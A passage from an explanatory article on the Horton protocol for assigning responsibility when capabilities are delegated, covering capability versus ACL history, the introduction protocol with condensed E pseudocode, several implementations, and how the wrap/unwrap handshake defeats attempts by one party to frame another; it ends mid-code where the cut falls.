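# The Horton protocol: recording who is responsible when capabilities are delegated

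## Why capability systems were said to be unable to assign blame

Horton is a protocol for programs that give each other access to files, web pages, services and other objects. It lets each party log who made a request and who was responsible for serving it, without a central register of users. *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (Mark S. Miller, James E. Donnelley and Alan H. Karp, 2007) presented Horton as the answer to an old criticism of capability systems, in which a program can use only what it has been given access to. These systems are good at limiting the harm a program can do, but critics said their records couldn't show who was to blame for harm that did occur. The name, also a tribute to Dr. Seuss and *Horton Hears a Who!*, stands for Higher-Order Responsibility Tracking of Objects in Networks.

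### Capabilities and access control lists

On an ordinary desktop computer, Solitaire needs only a window and perhaps a file for its scores. The operating system gives it far more access, because it treats the program as acting for the person who started it. Every file has an access control list (ACL), which records what each user may do to it. If Solitaire tries to open the user's tax return, the system finds the user's name on that file's ACL and allows it. The game has no reason to do this, but a copy infected with a virus might. Miller and colleagues chose Solitaire as their example because it runs with all its user's privileges, so a corrupted copy can destroy whatever the user could destroy.

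Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed capabilities in 1966. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and permits its use. In a capability system, the user's name plays no part in deciding whether to allow access. If Solitaire starts with references only to its window and its score file, it can reach only those two things. It cannot reach the tax return, because it holds no reference to it and cannot make one up. In the strict form, called an object-capability system, objects affect each other only by sending messages on references they hold. A program can then gain access to somebody else's existing object only if a holder of a reference passes it on.

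Paul Karger's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Improving security and performance for capability systems* (1988), starts from a table devised by Butler Lampson. It has a row for each active party and a column for each object, and each cell lists the party's rights to the object. An ACL is a column, which the system stores with the object, and a capability list is a row, which the party holds. Both contain the same information, but some questions take much less work to answer with one than with the other. A single capability list shows which objects a party can reach, but finding everyone who can reach a given object requires searching every capability list on the machine. With ACLs, one list is enough to find everyone who can reach an object, while finding all the objects a party can reach requires searching every ACL. Karger observed that people ask who can reach an object far more often than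 they ask what a party can reach, above all when a security officer is investigating an incident. He gave this as the reason most commercial systems used ACLs.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) called the formal equivalence of the two designs a myth that hides the advantages of capabilities. The Solitaire case illustrates part of this argument, since on the desktop machine the game has no row of its own in Lampson's table and uses its user's row instead. In *Comparing capability systems*, an online discussion with Karp (2026), Miller again distinguished four models: ACLs as columns, capabilities as rows, capabilities as keys, and object-capabilities. Karger's description fits the second model, and Horton belongs to the fourth.

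Capabilities are more common than their reputation suggests. Kenton Varda, who designed the Cloudflare Workers platform around them, argued in an exchange with Karp in *Capabilities in production systems* (2025) that Android's Binder and Chrome's Mojo are also capability systems, though people do not always call them that. Most programmers still learn Linux-style permissions and ACLs first. At a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) community group meeting, summarised in the group's *CCG Atlantic Weekly 2026-01-27*, Joe Andrieu named this teaching as a significant barrier to adopting something as different as capabilities.

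### Proactive and reactive control

Starting Solitaire with only two references is an example of proactive control, which means limiting in advance what a program can do. Reactive control means finding out who caused harm and suspending their access. Miller and colleagues argue that users need both, using a wiki as an example. Strangers can edit the wiki's pages but can only read the page history. If a vandal fills a page with abuse, someone restores the last good version, identifies the vandal and blocks them.

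If strangers can also write to the page history, a vandal can destroy the page and every earlier version, and suspending the vandal afterwards won't restore them. Reactive control always follows at least one act of harm, so it is useful mainly where somebody can repair that harm, and proactive control is needed to keep the harm repairable. Proactive control also depends on reactive control. A wiki that nobody can write to is safe but useless, and no write permission can allow helpful edits while blocking abusive ones in advance. Some strangers will misuse any useful access they are given, and the operator needs a workable idea of who they are.

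Each design does half of this well. An ACL system attaches a user's name to every action, so it can log the name and later remove it from the list. The name may mislead. Miller and colleagues write that the tag identifies the user an action "allegedly" serves, and if a virus in Solitaire deletes a shared file, the log will name the person who was playing cards. Still, the administrator has an account to suspend. The ACL system is bad at keeping Solitaire away from the shared file. Capability systems do that well, but they seemed unable to provide the log.

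### The criticism

Suppose Carol runs a wiki page, an object C, and gives Alice a capability for it. Alice passes a copy to Bob. Later, a message sent using that capability replaces the page with abuse. Alice's copy and Bob's are the same reference, so the message does not show which of them sent it. Carol can record only that somebody with a valid capability overwrote the page, and if she disables the capability, she shuts out the innocent party as well as the guilty one.

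Miller made the same point with a car key in a 2019 keynote in Prague, which the software company Agoric lists as *Architectures of Robust Openness*. He described a key as picking out one car, operating it and giving the holder the right to drive it, without identifying the driver. The holder can lend it to a friend without involving any authority. But if the car is later found dented, the key doesn't show who was driving. This account of the talk comes from *Miller (2019) Architectures of Robust Openness*, notes in the Authority Delegation Garden Patch, which Christopher Allen put online for a conversation with Miller about delegation among AI agents and other systems.

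In their 2007 paper, Miller and colleagues summarise the criticism as the claim that capability systems "cannot record who to blame for which action". They say that this had led some people to give up the benefits of capabilities altogether, and they trace the criticism to *Traditional Capability-Based Systems* (1987), a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses by Gligor, Huskamp and colleagues. The report modelled a "traditional" capability system and analysed whether it could meet the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, the standard by which the US National Computer Security Center rated secure products. Its intended readers included the Center's evaluation teams. People from the capability field reviewed its drafts, including Norman Hardy and Susan Rajunas of Key Logic, the firm that sold the capability-based operating system KeyKOS.

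The complaint that capability systems can't show who has access to an object is easy to confuse with the complaint that they can't show who used it. Karger's thesis has a chapter on the first, which he calls the traceability-of-access problem, but Carol wants to know who used the object. A complete list of holders would only narrow her suspects to Alice and Bob. A good log would give her the user's name even if she didn't know how many people held the capability. She probably wouldn't know that if the holders ran their own machines and nobody could search them all.

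By 2007 the defenders of capabilities thought they had dealt with the other standard objections. Miller, Yee and Shapiro had argued against the beliefs that capability systems cannot confine a program and that nobody can revoke a capability. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro had explained that researchers "proved" such things by analyzing only the arrangement of the access graph, meaning who holds a reference to what, and not how the objects in the graph behave.

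Horton extends two simple patterns that show why behaviour matters. A caretaker, which goes back to David Redell's 1974 work, is an object that forwards messages to another object until its owner switches it off. A logging forwarder, which Marc Stiegler described in 2004, forwards messages and records each one.

Carol can give Alice a forwarder labeled "Alice" in place of C itself. Carol can then log the messages sent through it and switch it off. This works until Alice passes the forwarder to Bob. The log then records Bob's messages under Alice's name, and switching off the forwarder cuts off both of them. Carol needs a second forwarder, labeled "Bob", at the moment Alice shares her access, even though Carol may never have dealt with Bob and trusts neither of them. Miller and colleagues describe their main contribution as the "inductive formation of these patterns among mutually suspicious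 parties". Given sound relationships between Alice and Bob and between Alice and Carol, Horton creates a new one between Bob and Carol.

Some capability advocates have directed the same criticism at ACL systems. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Do capabilities work?* (2015) cited Horton as a way to recover an entire chain of delegation, and added that getting the same information from an ACL system is "at best, much harder". The claim has some merit. An ACL log shows which account acted, but if Alice lets Bob work through her account, the log does not record Bob's involvement, just as Carol's first forwarder did not.

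### Three ways of combining identity with capabilities

In the 2019 keynote, Miller described three ways to get a system with both kinds of control and said that only one works.

The first starts with an ACL system and adds capability practices to it. Polaris does this on Windows and Plash on Unix. Both restrict what an application can access without requiring changes to the application or the operating system. Under Polaris, for example, Solitaire need not have access to all of its user's files. According to the notes in the Authority Delegation Garden Patch, Miller called such systems "interesting and worth studying" but said they "only help one more level deep, and then they stop helping". This plausibly means that the user can confine Solitaire, but Solitaire gains no similar way to confine a plug-in it loads.

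The second route builds both mechanisms into the system's foundations and allows an action only if both permit it. Its best-known advocates are Karger and Andrew Herbert. Maurice Wilkes arranged a meeting between them in late 1981, when Karger was "squarely in the access-control-list camp". Herbert had worked on the Cambridge Capability System and believed that capabilities could model whatever anyone needed. They agreed that conventional capability systems had serious weaknesses and that a new capability architecture could fix them. Their joint paper appeared in 1984, and Karger's thesis develops the design under the name SCAP.

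The thesis gives an example of a stolen capability. A user V writes a program M that computes missile trajectories, hoping to use it to obtain another user U's data, D. When U runs M and passes it a capability for D, M secretly saves a copy of the capability in a file. Later V runs M, which retrieves the copy and gives it to him. In a conventional capability system, V can now access D, because anyone who holds a capability can use it. In SCAP, V must also be on D's ACL. The first time a running instance of M uses the capability, the security kernel, the trusted core of the system, checks the ACL for the name of the logged-in user. V is not on the list, so he cannot use the stolen capability. Another advantage, according to Karger, is that the security officer can see who has access to D from one list, and can withdraw access by editing that list and clearing the kernel's cache of earlier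 checks. He acknowledged that M could still copy the contents of D into another object that V may read. To prevent this, he relied on further rules, which owners cannot waive, about information moving between security levels.

According to Allen's notes again, Miller thought this "intuitively obvious approach" gave "the worst of both worlds" when people composed systems out of it. Karger's example suggests what he may have had in mind. If V is instead an honest colleague and U wants V to have the data, handing over the capability achieves nothing until someone with control of the ACL adds V's name. The combination therefore loses the easy delegation that makes capabilities attractive. Karger would presumably reply that this is the purpose of the check, since M can steal from a system in which any holder can extend access to anyone. The disagreement is over whether a holder should be able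 to decide alone who else gets access.

The hybrid helps less with assigning blame than one might expect. SCAP consults the list on first use and relies on the cached result afterwards. The kernel has the user's name when it consults the list, so a designer could add a log there. As Karger describes it, however, the mechanism only identifies who has access, so it does not answer Carol's question about who acted.

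Horton takes the third route, building identity out of ordinary capability objects on top of unchanged capability foundations. Miller's political reason is that somebody has to maintain an ACL system's mapping from names to permissions, and whoever does so can also censor. This mattered to his Prague audience, who were building decentralised social networks. His practical reason is that Horton can, according to Miller and colleagues, sit between existing application objects without changes to those objects or the system that runs them, so the proactive control that capabilities already provide stays in place.

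### The exchange of December 2009

Miller soon used the Horton paper in a debate on the mailing list of the W3C's web applications group. Adam Barth had doubted that a committee could design around a difference in security philosophy that went back to the 1970s, and thought the scientific community was better placed to debate it. Miller replied on 13 December 2009 that, as far as he could tell, the last words in the scientific literature were the Horton paper and the earlier refutations it cites. He asked for any published reply. If there was none, he saw a few possible explanations. Researchers might be ignorant of the work or avoiding it, which is what he believed. The case against it might be too obvious to need stating. Or researchers might have looked and found no flaw, in which case the work should legitimately stand.

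Maciej Stachowiak, writing from an Apple address, replied less than two hours later. He said that after several readings he accepted that Horton apparently lets one associate communication with an identity in an object-capability system, and so supports logging and reactively restricting access. But he found no argument in the paper that capability models are superior in general. The literature on Miller's list seemed to him to be mostly about whether capability systems have various technical flaws and whether they can match things that ACL systems do, which did not settle how to design secure systems. He also noted that much of the 1987 report concerns the \*-property, which he said he had learned about only a few minutes earlier. This rule, that a program cleared for secret material must not write to less secret places, was not something the group was trying to enforce on the web.

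Miller and Stachowiak disagreed more about what follows from Horton than about Horton itself. Miller treated the debate as a list of objections to capabilities, the last of which had now been answered. Stachowiak thought that answering an objection removed a reason to reject capabilities but didn't settle whether to choose them. He asked anyone with a relevant theoretical result to show how it applied to the specific protocols the group was considering.

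### Sealed boxes and identities

To attach names to actions, Horton needs something to serve as a name, and it has no user accounts to draw on. It builds one from a pattern that J. H. Morris published in 1973, the sealer and unsealer. These are a pair of operations: what the first puts in a box, only the second can take out. Suppose Carol wants to get a message to Bob and has only Alice to carry it. In E, the programming language of the paper's example code, the two steps look roughly like this:

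```
box := whoBob.seal("the spare key is under the mat")
beBob.unseal(box)    # returns "the spare key is under the mat"
```

Carol performs the first step and gives the box to Alice. Alice can hold it, copy it or throw it away, but she cannot see inside it. Bob performs the second step and reads the message. The contents can be text or any reference, including a capability, so Carol can send Bob access to an object through Alice without Alice being able to use that access.

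In Horton, the sealing half is a party's Who object, which serves as that party's public identity. If Carol holds Bob's Who, she can seal a box for him and record the same Who in her log as the party to blame. The unsealing half is the Be object, which Bob keeps private, and whoever holds it counts as Bob.

The Who and Be objects deliberately resemble the keys in public-key cryptography. As Miller and colleagues point out, a public encryption key identifies whoever knows the matching private key, and knowing the private key amounts to the ability to be that party. Certificate systems such as SPKI build delegation directly on key pairs. Within a single memory-safe language, the Who and Be objects need no cryptography, because the language prevents a program from looking inside an object that does not expose its contents.

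A Who stands for something larger than an object. The object that sent an abusive message may no longer exist by the time anyone reads the log, so blaming it would be pointless. According to notes on the keynote in the Authority Delegation Garden Patch, Miller therefore kept permission fine-grained but assigned responsibility to larger units. Alice, her software and her user interface count as one unit. If abuse reaches Bob from that unit, he can stop accepting its requests without caring whether the abuse came "because Alice is running malware or because Alice has turned evil".

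The pair has one limitation that matters when strangers exchange boxes. Anyone who holds Bob's Who can seal a box for him. If Alice delivers a box and tells Bob it comes from Carol, he knows that nobody else could have opened it, but he has only Alice's word that Carol sealed it.

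## Alice introduces Bob to Carol: the protocol step by step

Miller and colleagues explain Horton with one line of code, `b.foo(c)`. Alice's object A runs it to send the message "foo" to Bob's object B, with a reference to Carol's object C as the argument. Suppose A is Alice's text editor, B is Bob's proofreading service, C is again Carol's wiki page, and "foo" means "proofread this page". Alice can already reach both the service and the page, but Bob can't reach the page, so B can't proofread it yet.

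If A passed on its own reference, Carol would again be unable to tell Bob's edits from Alice's. Horton therefore places additional objects between A, B and C. By the time B receives the message, Carol has created a separate access point for Bob, labelled with his name.

### The two existing paths

What A holds under the names `b` and `c` are two proxies, P1 and P2, which belong to Alice. Each leads to a stub that belongs to the other party:

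```
A -> P1 -> S1 -> B     Alice's access to Bob's service
A -> P2 -> S2 -> C     Alice's access to Carol's page
```

A proxy, the caller's intermediary, logs outgoing requests and stores the Who of the party responsible for serving them, which is Bob's for P1 and Carol's for P2. A stub, the receiver's intermediary, logs incoming requests and stores the Who of the party responsible for making them, which is Alice's for both S1 and S2. Alice's log therefore identifies Bob as the party responsible if the proofreading is bad, and Bob's log identifies Alice if a flood of requests arrives through S1.

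At the end of the run there should be a third path of the same form:

```
B -> P3 -> S3 -> C     Bob's access to Carol's page
```

### Alice's proxy asks for an introduction

The message "foo" arrives at P1, which has no method of that name. In E, a programmer can end an object's definition with a match clause, which catches every message that the named methods don't cover and turns it into data, namely the message's name and a list of its arguments. One proxy definition can therefore stand in for any object. P1 now has the text "foo" and a list containing P2.

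P1 could forward P2 to Bob unchanged, but then B's requests would travel through Alice's proxy to S2, and Carol would log them under Alice's name. P1 does this instead (the pseudocode here and below condenses the published E code and fills in the values for this case):

```
# P1, which stores whoBob and a reference to S1
(S2, whoCarol) = the stub and the Who stored in P2
gift = S2.intro(whoBob)
S1.deliver("foo", [gift, whoCarol])
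```

In the first step, which happens entirely on Alice's side, P1 gets the reference to C's stub and Carol's Who from P2, which stores both. In the second step, Alice in effect tells Carol that she would like to share her access to C with Bob, and asks for a stub that he can use. P1 takes Bob's Who from its own storage, so Alice introduces Bob under the same identity that she holds responsible for B. The third step can't begin until Carol replies.

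### Carol makes a stub for Bob

S2 receives the request and runs two lines:

```
# S2, which stores beCarol, whoAlice and C
S3 = makeStub(beCarol, whoBob, C)
return wrap(S3, whoBob, beCarol)
```

S3 leads to the same page as S2 and differs only in the name it stores. Carol lacked this second forwarder in the simpler scheme.

Carol now has to get S3 to Bob, but her reply goes back through Alice. If Carol sent S3 unwrapped, Alice could keep it and use it to send messages that Carol would blame on Bob. Carol therefore wraps S3 as a gift. Only Bob can open the gift, and it yields a stub only if Carol provides it.

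Between the two lines, a comment in the published code marks where Carol can check and log the introduction. The code doesn't implement a check, but Carol could refuse Alice's request at this point, before she has sent out any stub.

### Bob unwraps the stub

P1 now has the gift. It pairs the gift with Carol's Who and sends both to S1, along with the name of the original message. Bob's side does the rest:

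```
# S1, which stores beBob, whoAlice and B
S3 = unwrap(gift, whoCarol, beBob)
P3 = makeProxy(whoCarol, S3)
B.foo(P3)
```

Unwrapping gives Bob S3, the stub that Carol made for him. S1 builds a proxy, P3, around the stub and stores Carol's Who in it, so that Carol will be identified in Bob's log if the page later turns out to be unreliable. The last line uses an E primitive that sends a message whose name is determined at run time. B receives "foo" with P3 as its argument and can treat P3 as the page. B's requests go from P3 to S3 and then to C.

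B did not need to know about Horton. The new path from B to C has the same form as the original path from A to C, so if B passes P3 to an object of Dave's, P3 and S3 will have the roles that P2 and S2 had here.

### Why real code does not use getGuts

In the published E code, P1 reads the contents of P2 by calling a method named `getGuts`, which returns the stub and the Who. Miller and colleagues use this method to keep the example short. Their actual implementation does not use it, because any object that holds a proxy could call it, including the application objects.

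Suppose Alice's text editor, A, has a bug or a virus. With `getGuts`, A could take S2 out of P2 and send its requests straight to Carol. Carol would still correctly blame Alice, but Alice would have no log of the requests and couldn't stop them by shutting off P2. A could also hand P1 an imitation proxy whose own `getGuts` method returned any stub and any Who its programmer chose. Even if A worked correctly, it could never call a method named `getGuts` on Carol's page, because P2 would answer the call itself.

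Rights amplification solves these problems. C2 Wiki's *Rights Amplification* defines it as a mechanism that combines two or more authorities to produce a new one. For example, getting at the contents of a sealed box takes both the box and its unsealer. For proxies, the simplest arrangement is a private table that no application object can reach. When Alice's Horton code makes a proxy, it records the stub and the Who in this table, with the proxy as the key. P1 has access to the table, so when A passes it P2, it can look up P2's stub and Who. A can only send messages through P2, because it has no access to the table. Looking up an imitation proxy fails because the table has no entry for it.

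### What each party logs

An honest run involves five log entries, if B goes on to use the page:

| Where | Whose log | What happened | Party named |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Alice's | "foo" goes out | Bob, for serving it |
| S2 | Carol's | a request to introduce Bob comes in | Alice, for making it |
| S1 | Bob's | "foo" comes in | Alice, for making it |
| P3 | Bob's | B's request to the page goes out | Carol, for serving it |
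| S3 | Carol's | B's request to the page comes in | Bob, for making it |

P2 logs nothing, because no message passes through it. P1 looks up its contents and contacts S2 directly.

Carol's entry at S2 is the one that connects Alice, Bob and the page. Alice's Horton code also has this information when it forwards the message, and could log it, but a minimal log at P1 would show only that she sent "foo" to Bob. P3 stores Carol's name but not Alice's, so unless Bob's code records more than the minimum, he can't tell from P3 alone who introduced him to the page.

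In the published code, Bob's log entry for "foo" comes after S1 has unwrapped the gift and built P3, so if unwrapping fails with an error, Bob has no record of the attempt. *Horton in JavaScript*, a version that the GitHub user tvcutsem published in 2023, logs the request before unwrapping, so a failed delivery still leaves a record with Alice's name on it. Logging first seems better for a protocol meant to help people find out who caused trouble, although logging later has the advantage that by then Bob knows whose object he has been given.

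### The number of messages

Reading the code with an eye to which party each object belongs to, one finds four calls that cross from one party to another:

1. Alice to Carol: P1 sends `intro` to S2, and the gift comes back as the reply.
2. Alice to Bob: P1 sends `deliver` to S1.
3. Bob to Carol: Bob's unwrapping code asks Carol for the contents of the gift.
4. Carol to Bob: Carol hands over S3.

With a bare reference there is one call, from Alice to Bob, and Carol plays no part in it.

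The difference is larger if the parties are on separate machines and one also counts the replies. The published code is sequential, so every call waits for its reply. Seven messages therefore have to cross the network before B receives "foo": the request for an introduction and its reply, the delivery, and two calls and their replies for the unwrapping. With a bare reference, B receives "foo" after one message. Bob has S3 after the fifth message, so a networked version could probably save a little time by continuing from there.

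These figures assume that each party can seal boxes locally. Wrapping and unwrapping involve sealing one box for Bob and one for Carol, and Miller and colleagues describe all copies of a party's Who as references to the same object. If that object were on its owner's machine, each sealing would require another call, bringing the total to six.

A message can also carry more than one capability. Each needs its own introduction and unwrapping, but they share one delivery, so a message with k capabilities takes 3k + 1 calls between parties. Sending Bob three pages to proofread would take ten calls. A message with no capabilities takes one call, the same as without Horton.

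The protocol therefore adds calls between the parties only when access is shared. Once Bob has P3, each ordinary request to the page crosses between the parties once, from P3 to S3, as it would with a bare reference. Carol also has to be reachable when Alice shares the page, because only Carol can make S3, and this may matter more in practice than the extra calls. The paper reports no timings, so all of these numbers come from counting calls in the code.

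### First contact

The steps so far started from two working paths, one from A to B and one from A to C. Miller and colleagues compare the argument to a proof by induction. In the inductive case, they assume that these two paths already assign responsibility sensibly and have to show that the new path from B to C does too. If it does, Horton can keep extending the network one introduction at a time. The base case is how two parties with no Horton connection get their first one. In a draft dated 10 May 2007, Miller and colleagues wrote that Horton "contributes nothing to the issues of initial connectivity", and they treated only the inductive case.

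The gap is easy to see in programs that run Horton, because they have to start somewhere. In the JavaScript version, the test program creates Alice, Bob and Carol and then sets up the first path like this:

```
gift = bob.encodeFor(b, alice.who())
p1   = alice.decodeFrom(gift, bob.who())
```

The first line makes S1 with Alice's Who stored in it, and wraps it for Alice. The second unwraps it and builds P1 with Bob's Who. The same operations later carry S3 from Carol to Bob. The test program can give Alice and Bob each other's real Whos because it holds all three parties at once. Strangers have no such program, so somebody has to get the right Who to the right party by other means, such as a meeting in person or a message over a channel that both already trust. If a stranger gives Alice his own Who and says that it is Bob's, Horton will log the stranger's conduct under Bob's name.

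### What the simplified code leaves out

In the same draft, Miller and colleagues say that their code handles only the case in the illustration, a message with a single argument, which is a proxy, and no return value. P1's match clause fits only a list with exactly one item, and P3 comes from the same definition. If B calls a method on the page that takes no argument, such as one that returns its text, the printed code can't pass the call on, so Bob can be introduced to the page but can't yet read it.

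Miller and colleagues offer the simplified code on their download page as a test that readers can run, along with a list of the repairs a realistic system needs. The list starts with handling any number of arguments and ends with the complete system. The JavaScript version shows the first repair, in which P1 goes through the arguments one by one. It passes plain data such as numbers and text unchanged, since they give no access to anything, and requests an introduction for each proxy.

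If an argument is neither plain data nor a proxy, the JavaScript code stops with an error. This keeps Alice from accidentally leaking a bare reference, but it also keeps her from sharing her own objects, since she has no proxies for them. For instance, her editor can't give Bob's service an object that collects corrections. The function `encodeFor` makes and wraps a stub for such an object, but the proxy doesn't call it. A comment in the code also lists harmless records of data as a case that still needs an exception.

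Return values are harder to handle because they can also contain capabilities. The JavaScript version sends back whatever the receiving object returns, without wrapping it. That is fine for a count of spelling mistakes. But if B returned the page it was given, A would receive P3, Bob's own proxy. Alice's later edits through P3 would then reach S3, and Carol would log them under Bob's name. A complete system has to treat a returned capability as an introduction in the other direction, with Bob as the introducer.

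The minimal code also makes a new stub and a new proxy each time a reference is sent. If A sends B the same page twice, B receives two different proxies, and a program that compares them will treat them as two pages. Miller and colleagues want the application objects to work as if they were directly connected, but here they do so only if none of them checks whether two references are the same.

### The log of a running version

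In July 2018, ocaps, a Scala library for capabilities, added a version of Horton. The announcement, Terse Systems' *Responsibility Tracking in Ocaps*, includes a small program and the log it prints. The program follows the paper's case, except that when B gets "foo", it uses what it receives to send the message "hi" to C, which prints "hi". The number after each slash is the number of arguments.

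| Printed for | Entry | What produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | I ask Bob to: foo/1 | A sends "foo" to P1 |
| Carol | Alice asks me to: meet Bob | P1 requests an introduction from S2 |
| Bob | Alice asks me to: foo/1 | P1 delivers "foo" and the gift to S1 |
| Bob | I ask Carol to: hi/1 | B sends "hi" to P3 |
| Carol | Bob asks me to: meet Carol | P3 requests an introduction from S3 |
| Carol | Bob asks me to: hi/1 | P3 delivers "hi" to S3 |
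| (no party) | hi | C does what B asked |

The first three entries match the paper's sequence, except that Alice's entry comes before Carol's because the Scala proxy logs the request before doing anything else, while the published E code logs it after the introduction. By the fourth entry the new path is working. The sixth shows the result Carol wanted from Horton, since Bob's request has reached her page and her log records it under his name, not Alice's.

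The fifth entry looks wrong. Bob has no reason to introduce Carol to her own object, and the log shows one argument for "hi", a method that takes none. The source code in Terse Systems' *Responsibility Tracking (Horton)* explains both oddities. The Scala version kept the paper's restriction to one argument, so its `deliver` method always requires one. Since "hi" takes no arguments, the proxy for C passes itself. The program then treats the proxy like any other capability being shared. It looks up the proxy's stub, S3, and its Who, which is Carol's, and sends S3 a request to introduce the message's recipient, who is also Carol. Carol then makes a stub for herself.

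The JavaScript version, which accepts any number of arguments, confirms this reading. Its expected output for the same case has "hi/0" and no entry about meeting Carol. The stray entry is harmless in a demonstration, but in a log used to investigate abuse, it would record an introduction that no application object had requested. An investigator who didn't know the code might well spend time on it.

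### Other versions of Horton

Complete implementations in Java and E were available by the time the paper appeared at HotSec 07, a USENIX security workshop held in Boston in August 2007. The May draft had mentioned only the Java one.

The Scala version had to differ from the E code because Scala checks types before a program runs. A expects something of type B, with a method called `foo`, and the compiler won't accept a general-purpose object that catches every message. The programmer therefore writes a proxy for each type in advance, with one method for each message it can receive. The application objects don't change, but every new type requires more code, where the programmer can make mistakes. For instance, the "hi/1" in Bob's log is text that somebody typed into the proxy for C.

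JavaScript is closer to E in this respect, since it has a built-in kind of object that can intercept any method call. The JavaScript version fits in one short file, partly because making a sealed box takes little code within a single trusted language. To seal something, the code creates an empty object as the box and stores the contents in a private table, with the box as the key. The unsealer looks up the box in that table. Anyone else who examines the box finds an empty object. According to C2 Wiki, E's own sealers encrypt only when a box travels from one machine to another. Miller's GitHub account, erights, also has a copy of the program, titled *Horton in JavaScript*.

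Jonathan Frederickson wrote the implementation least intended as a demonstration, for Spritely Goblins, a system for programming with capabilities across a network. *WIP Horton implementation in Goblins* describes a first version, written in Racket, that performed introductions automatically when one proxy received another as an argument, and logged introductions and requests on both sides. It didn't yet reuse stubs, allow anyone to revoke access, or check that an argument was a proxy before trying to read its contents. The logs also lacked readable names, because Goblins' sealers have none and Frederickson hadn't connected a system for assigning them.

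Frederickson later moved the code to Guile, another language in the same family. In April 2023, he reported in a chat that the port was mostly on a par with the Racket version (Guix, *IRC channel logs*, 2023). By 27 December 2025 he was working on persistence, which means saving a system's objects so that they survive a restart. Horton needs this because if Carol's machine restarts and S3 is gone, Bob loses his access and Carol loses the object that connects his requests with his name. *Horton persistence progress* (Frederickson, 2025) describes an object that needed a reference to itself but kept receiving an unspecified value, for reasons he hadn't yet found.

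The Scala and JavaScript demonstrations run Alice, Bob and Carol inside a single program written by one person, and none of the three tries to cheat. The demonstrations show that the sequence works and that the logs contain the right names when everyone follows the protocol.

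## Alice tries to frame Bob, then Carol

The description of the honest run left out how Carol wraps the stub S3 as a gift and how Bob unwraps it. These two operations are the most intricate part of Horton, and the reason for their complexity is hard to see when Alice behaves well. Miller and colleagues justify it on their download page by breaking two simpler versions, with runnable code for both. Alice frames Bob in one and Carol in the other.

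### Framing Bob with an unwrapped stub

Suppose wrapping and unwrapping do nothing, so that Carol answers Alice's request for an introduction with S3 itself. Alice is supposed to pass S3 on to Bob, but she can use it first:

```
S3 = S2.intro(whoBob)
S3.deliver("replaceText", ["abuse"])
```

S3 stores Bob's Who, so Carol's log records that Bob replaced the page. Bob may not know the page exists, since Alice never has to send him anything. If Alice does pass S3 to Bob, his honest edits and her abuse arrive through the same stub, and Carol can't stop one without stopping the other. This is the same problem as with a shared capability, except that the log now lists an innocent party instead of nobody.

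Carol's log also shows that Alice asked for the introduction, which gives Carol one clue. Miller and colleagues note in their May 2007 draft that the false entry is a loss of security only if Carol believes she has independent evidence that Bob is not a pseudonym of Alice's. Without such evidence, she would hold Alice responsible for Bob's behaviour anyway. So the attack works best when Carol already knows and trusts Bob.

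### Framing Carol with a sealed stub

The obvious repair is for Carol to seal S3 with Bob's Who, so that Alice can no longer send anything through it.

But Alice also holds Bob's Who, and anyone who holds it can seal a box for him. She writes a false stub of her own and sends Bob this:

```
S1.deliver("foo", [whoBob.seal(falseStub), whoCarol])
```

Bob's code opens the box, finds a stub and builds P3 around it, with Carol's Who stored inside. When the proofreading service asks for the text of the page, the request goes to Alice's stub, which can return nonsense or throw away the corrections. Bob's code logs Carol as responsible for all of it. If he acts on the log, he will stop using Carol's services, although Carol took no part in the exchange and has no record of it. Alice could make the fraud harder to notice by forwarding most requests to the real page and spoiling only a few.

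The weakness arises because Bob's Who is a public sealer, so he can assume only that a box sealed with it contains something a stranger could have put there. *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, by Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, gives a machine-checked rule for when a program may share its sealer with untrusted code. Sharing is safe if every value the untrusted code could get hold of meets the condition that the program wants everything in its sealed boxes to meet. Here Bob wants that condition to be "Carol supplied this stub", and Alice's false stub doesn't meet it.

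### The provide and fill handshake

Bob therefore needs a way to make sure that the stub comes from Carol. In the published solution, the gift contains a function called `provide`, which Bob has to call to get the stub. The code below condenses the version that Miller and colleagues printed:

```
# Carol's side
wrap(S3, whoBob, beCarol):
    provide(fillBox):
        fill = beCarol.unseal(fillBox)
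        fill(S3)
    return whoBob.seal(provide)

# Bob's side
unwrap(gift, whoCarol, beBob):
    provide = beBob.unseal(gift)
    result  = null
    fill(s):
        result = s
    fillBox = whoCarol.seal(fill)
    provide(fillBox)
    return result
```

In an honest run, the order is as follows.

1. Carol makes `provide`, which has access to S3 and to her Be, and seals it for Bob. Alice carries the box.
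2. Bob opens the box. He now has a function that allegedly came from Carol, but he doesn't rely on that.
3. Bob creates an empty variable, `result`, and a function, `fill`, which puts whatever it receives into that variable. He seals `fill` for Carol.
4. Bob calls `provide` and passes it the sealed `fill`.
5. Carol's code opens the box with her Be and calls `fill` with S3.
6. Bob finds S3 in `result`.

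Only Bob can open the box containing `provide`, so only he can ask for the stub, and only Carol can open the box containing `fill`, so only she can answer. Bob learns that whoever put something in `result` could open a box he had just sealed for Carol, but he doesn't learn who made the gift.

### Both attacks against the handshake

To frame Bob, Alice needs S3. She has the gift, but opening it with `provide = beBob.unseal(gift)` requires Bob's Be. In the JavaScript version by tvcutsem, opening a box with the wrong unsealer stops the program with an error. Alice might instead deliver Carol's gift to Bob with her own Who in place of Carol's, so that Bob seals `fill` for her. But Bob hands the box directly to Carol's `provide`, which fails at `beCarol.unseal(fillBox)` because the box is sealed for Alice. Delivering the same gift to Bob twice doesn't help her either, because he just receives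 S3 again.

To frame Carol, Alice seals a `provide` function of her own for Bob and sends it with Carol's Who. Bob opens the box and calls her function as he would call Carol's, passing it a box that contains his `fill`. Alice needs `fill` to put a false stub in `result`, but she can't get past the same line, `beCarol.unseal(fillBox)`, this time because she doesn't have Carol's Be. Her function returns without calling `fill`, and `result` is still null.

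The printed code has a small flaw in that it doesn't check for null, so Bob's side builds P3 around a null value and stores Carol's Who in it. The first time the proofreading service uses P3, Bob's log records a request to Carol, and the request fails. Alice can thus make Carol look unreachable, though she can't serve false pages in Carol's name. Bob could fix this by checking `result` before building the proxy and, if it is null, recording a failed delivery under Alice's name.

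### A relay through Alice

Alice can't open Bob's `fill` box, but she can take it to someone who can. This suggests a relay, in which she gets Carol to answer Bob with the wrong stub. The code makes it possible to work out the result, though what follows is a deduction and not a published test:

```
giftForAlice = S2.intro(whoAlice)
provideA     = beAlice.unseal(giftForAlice)
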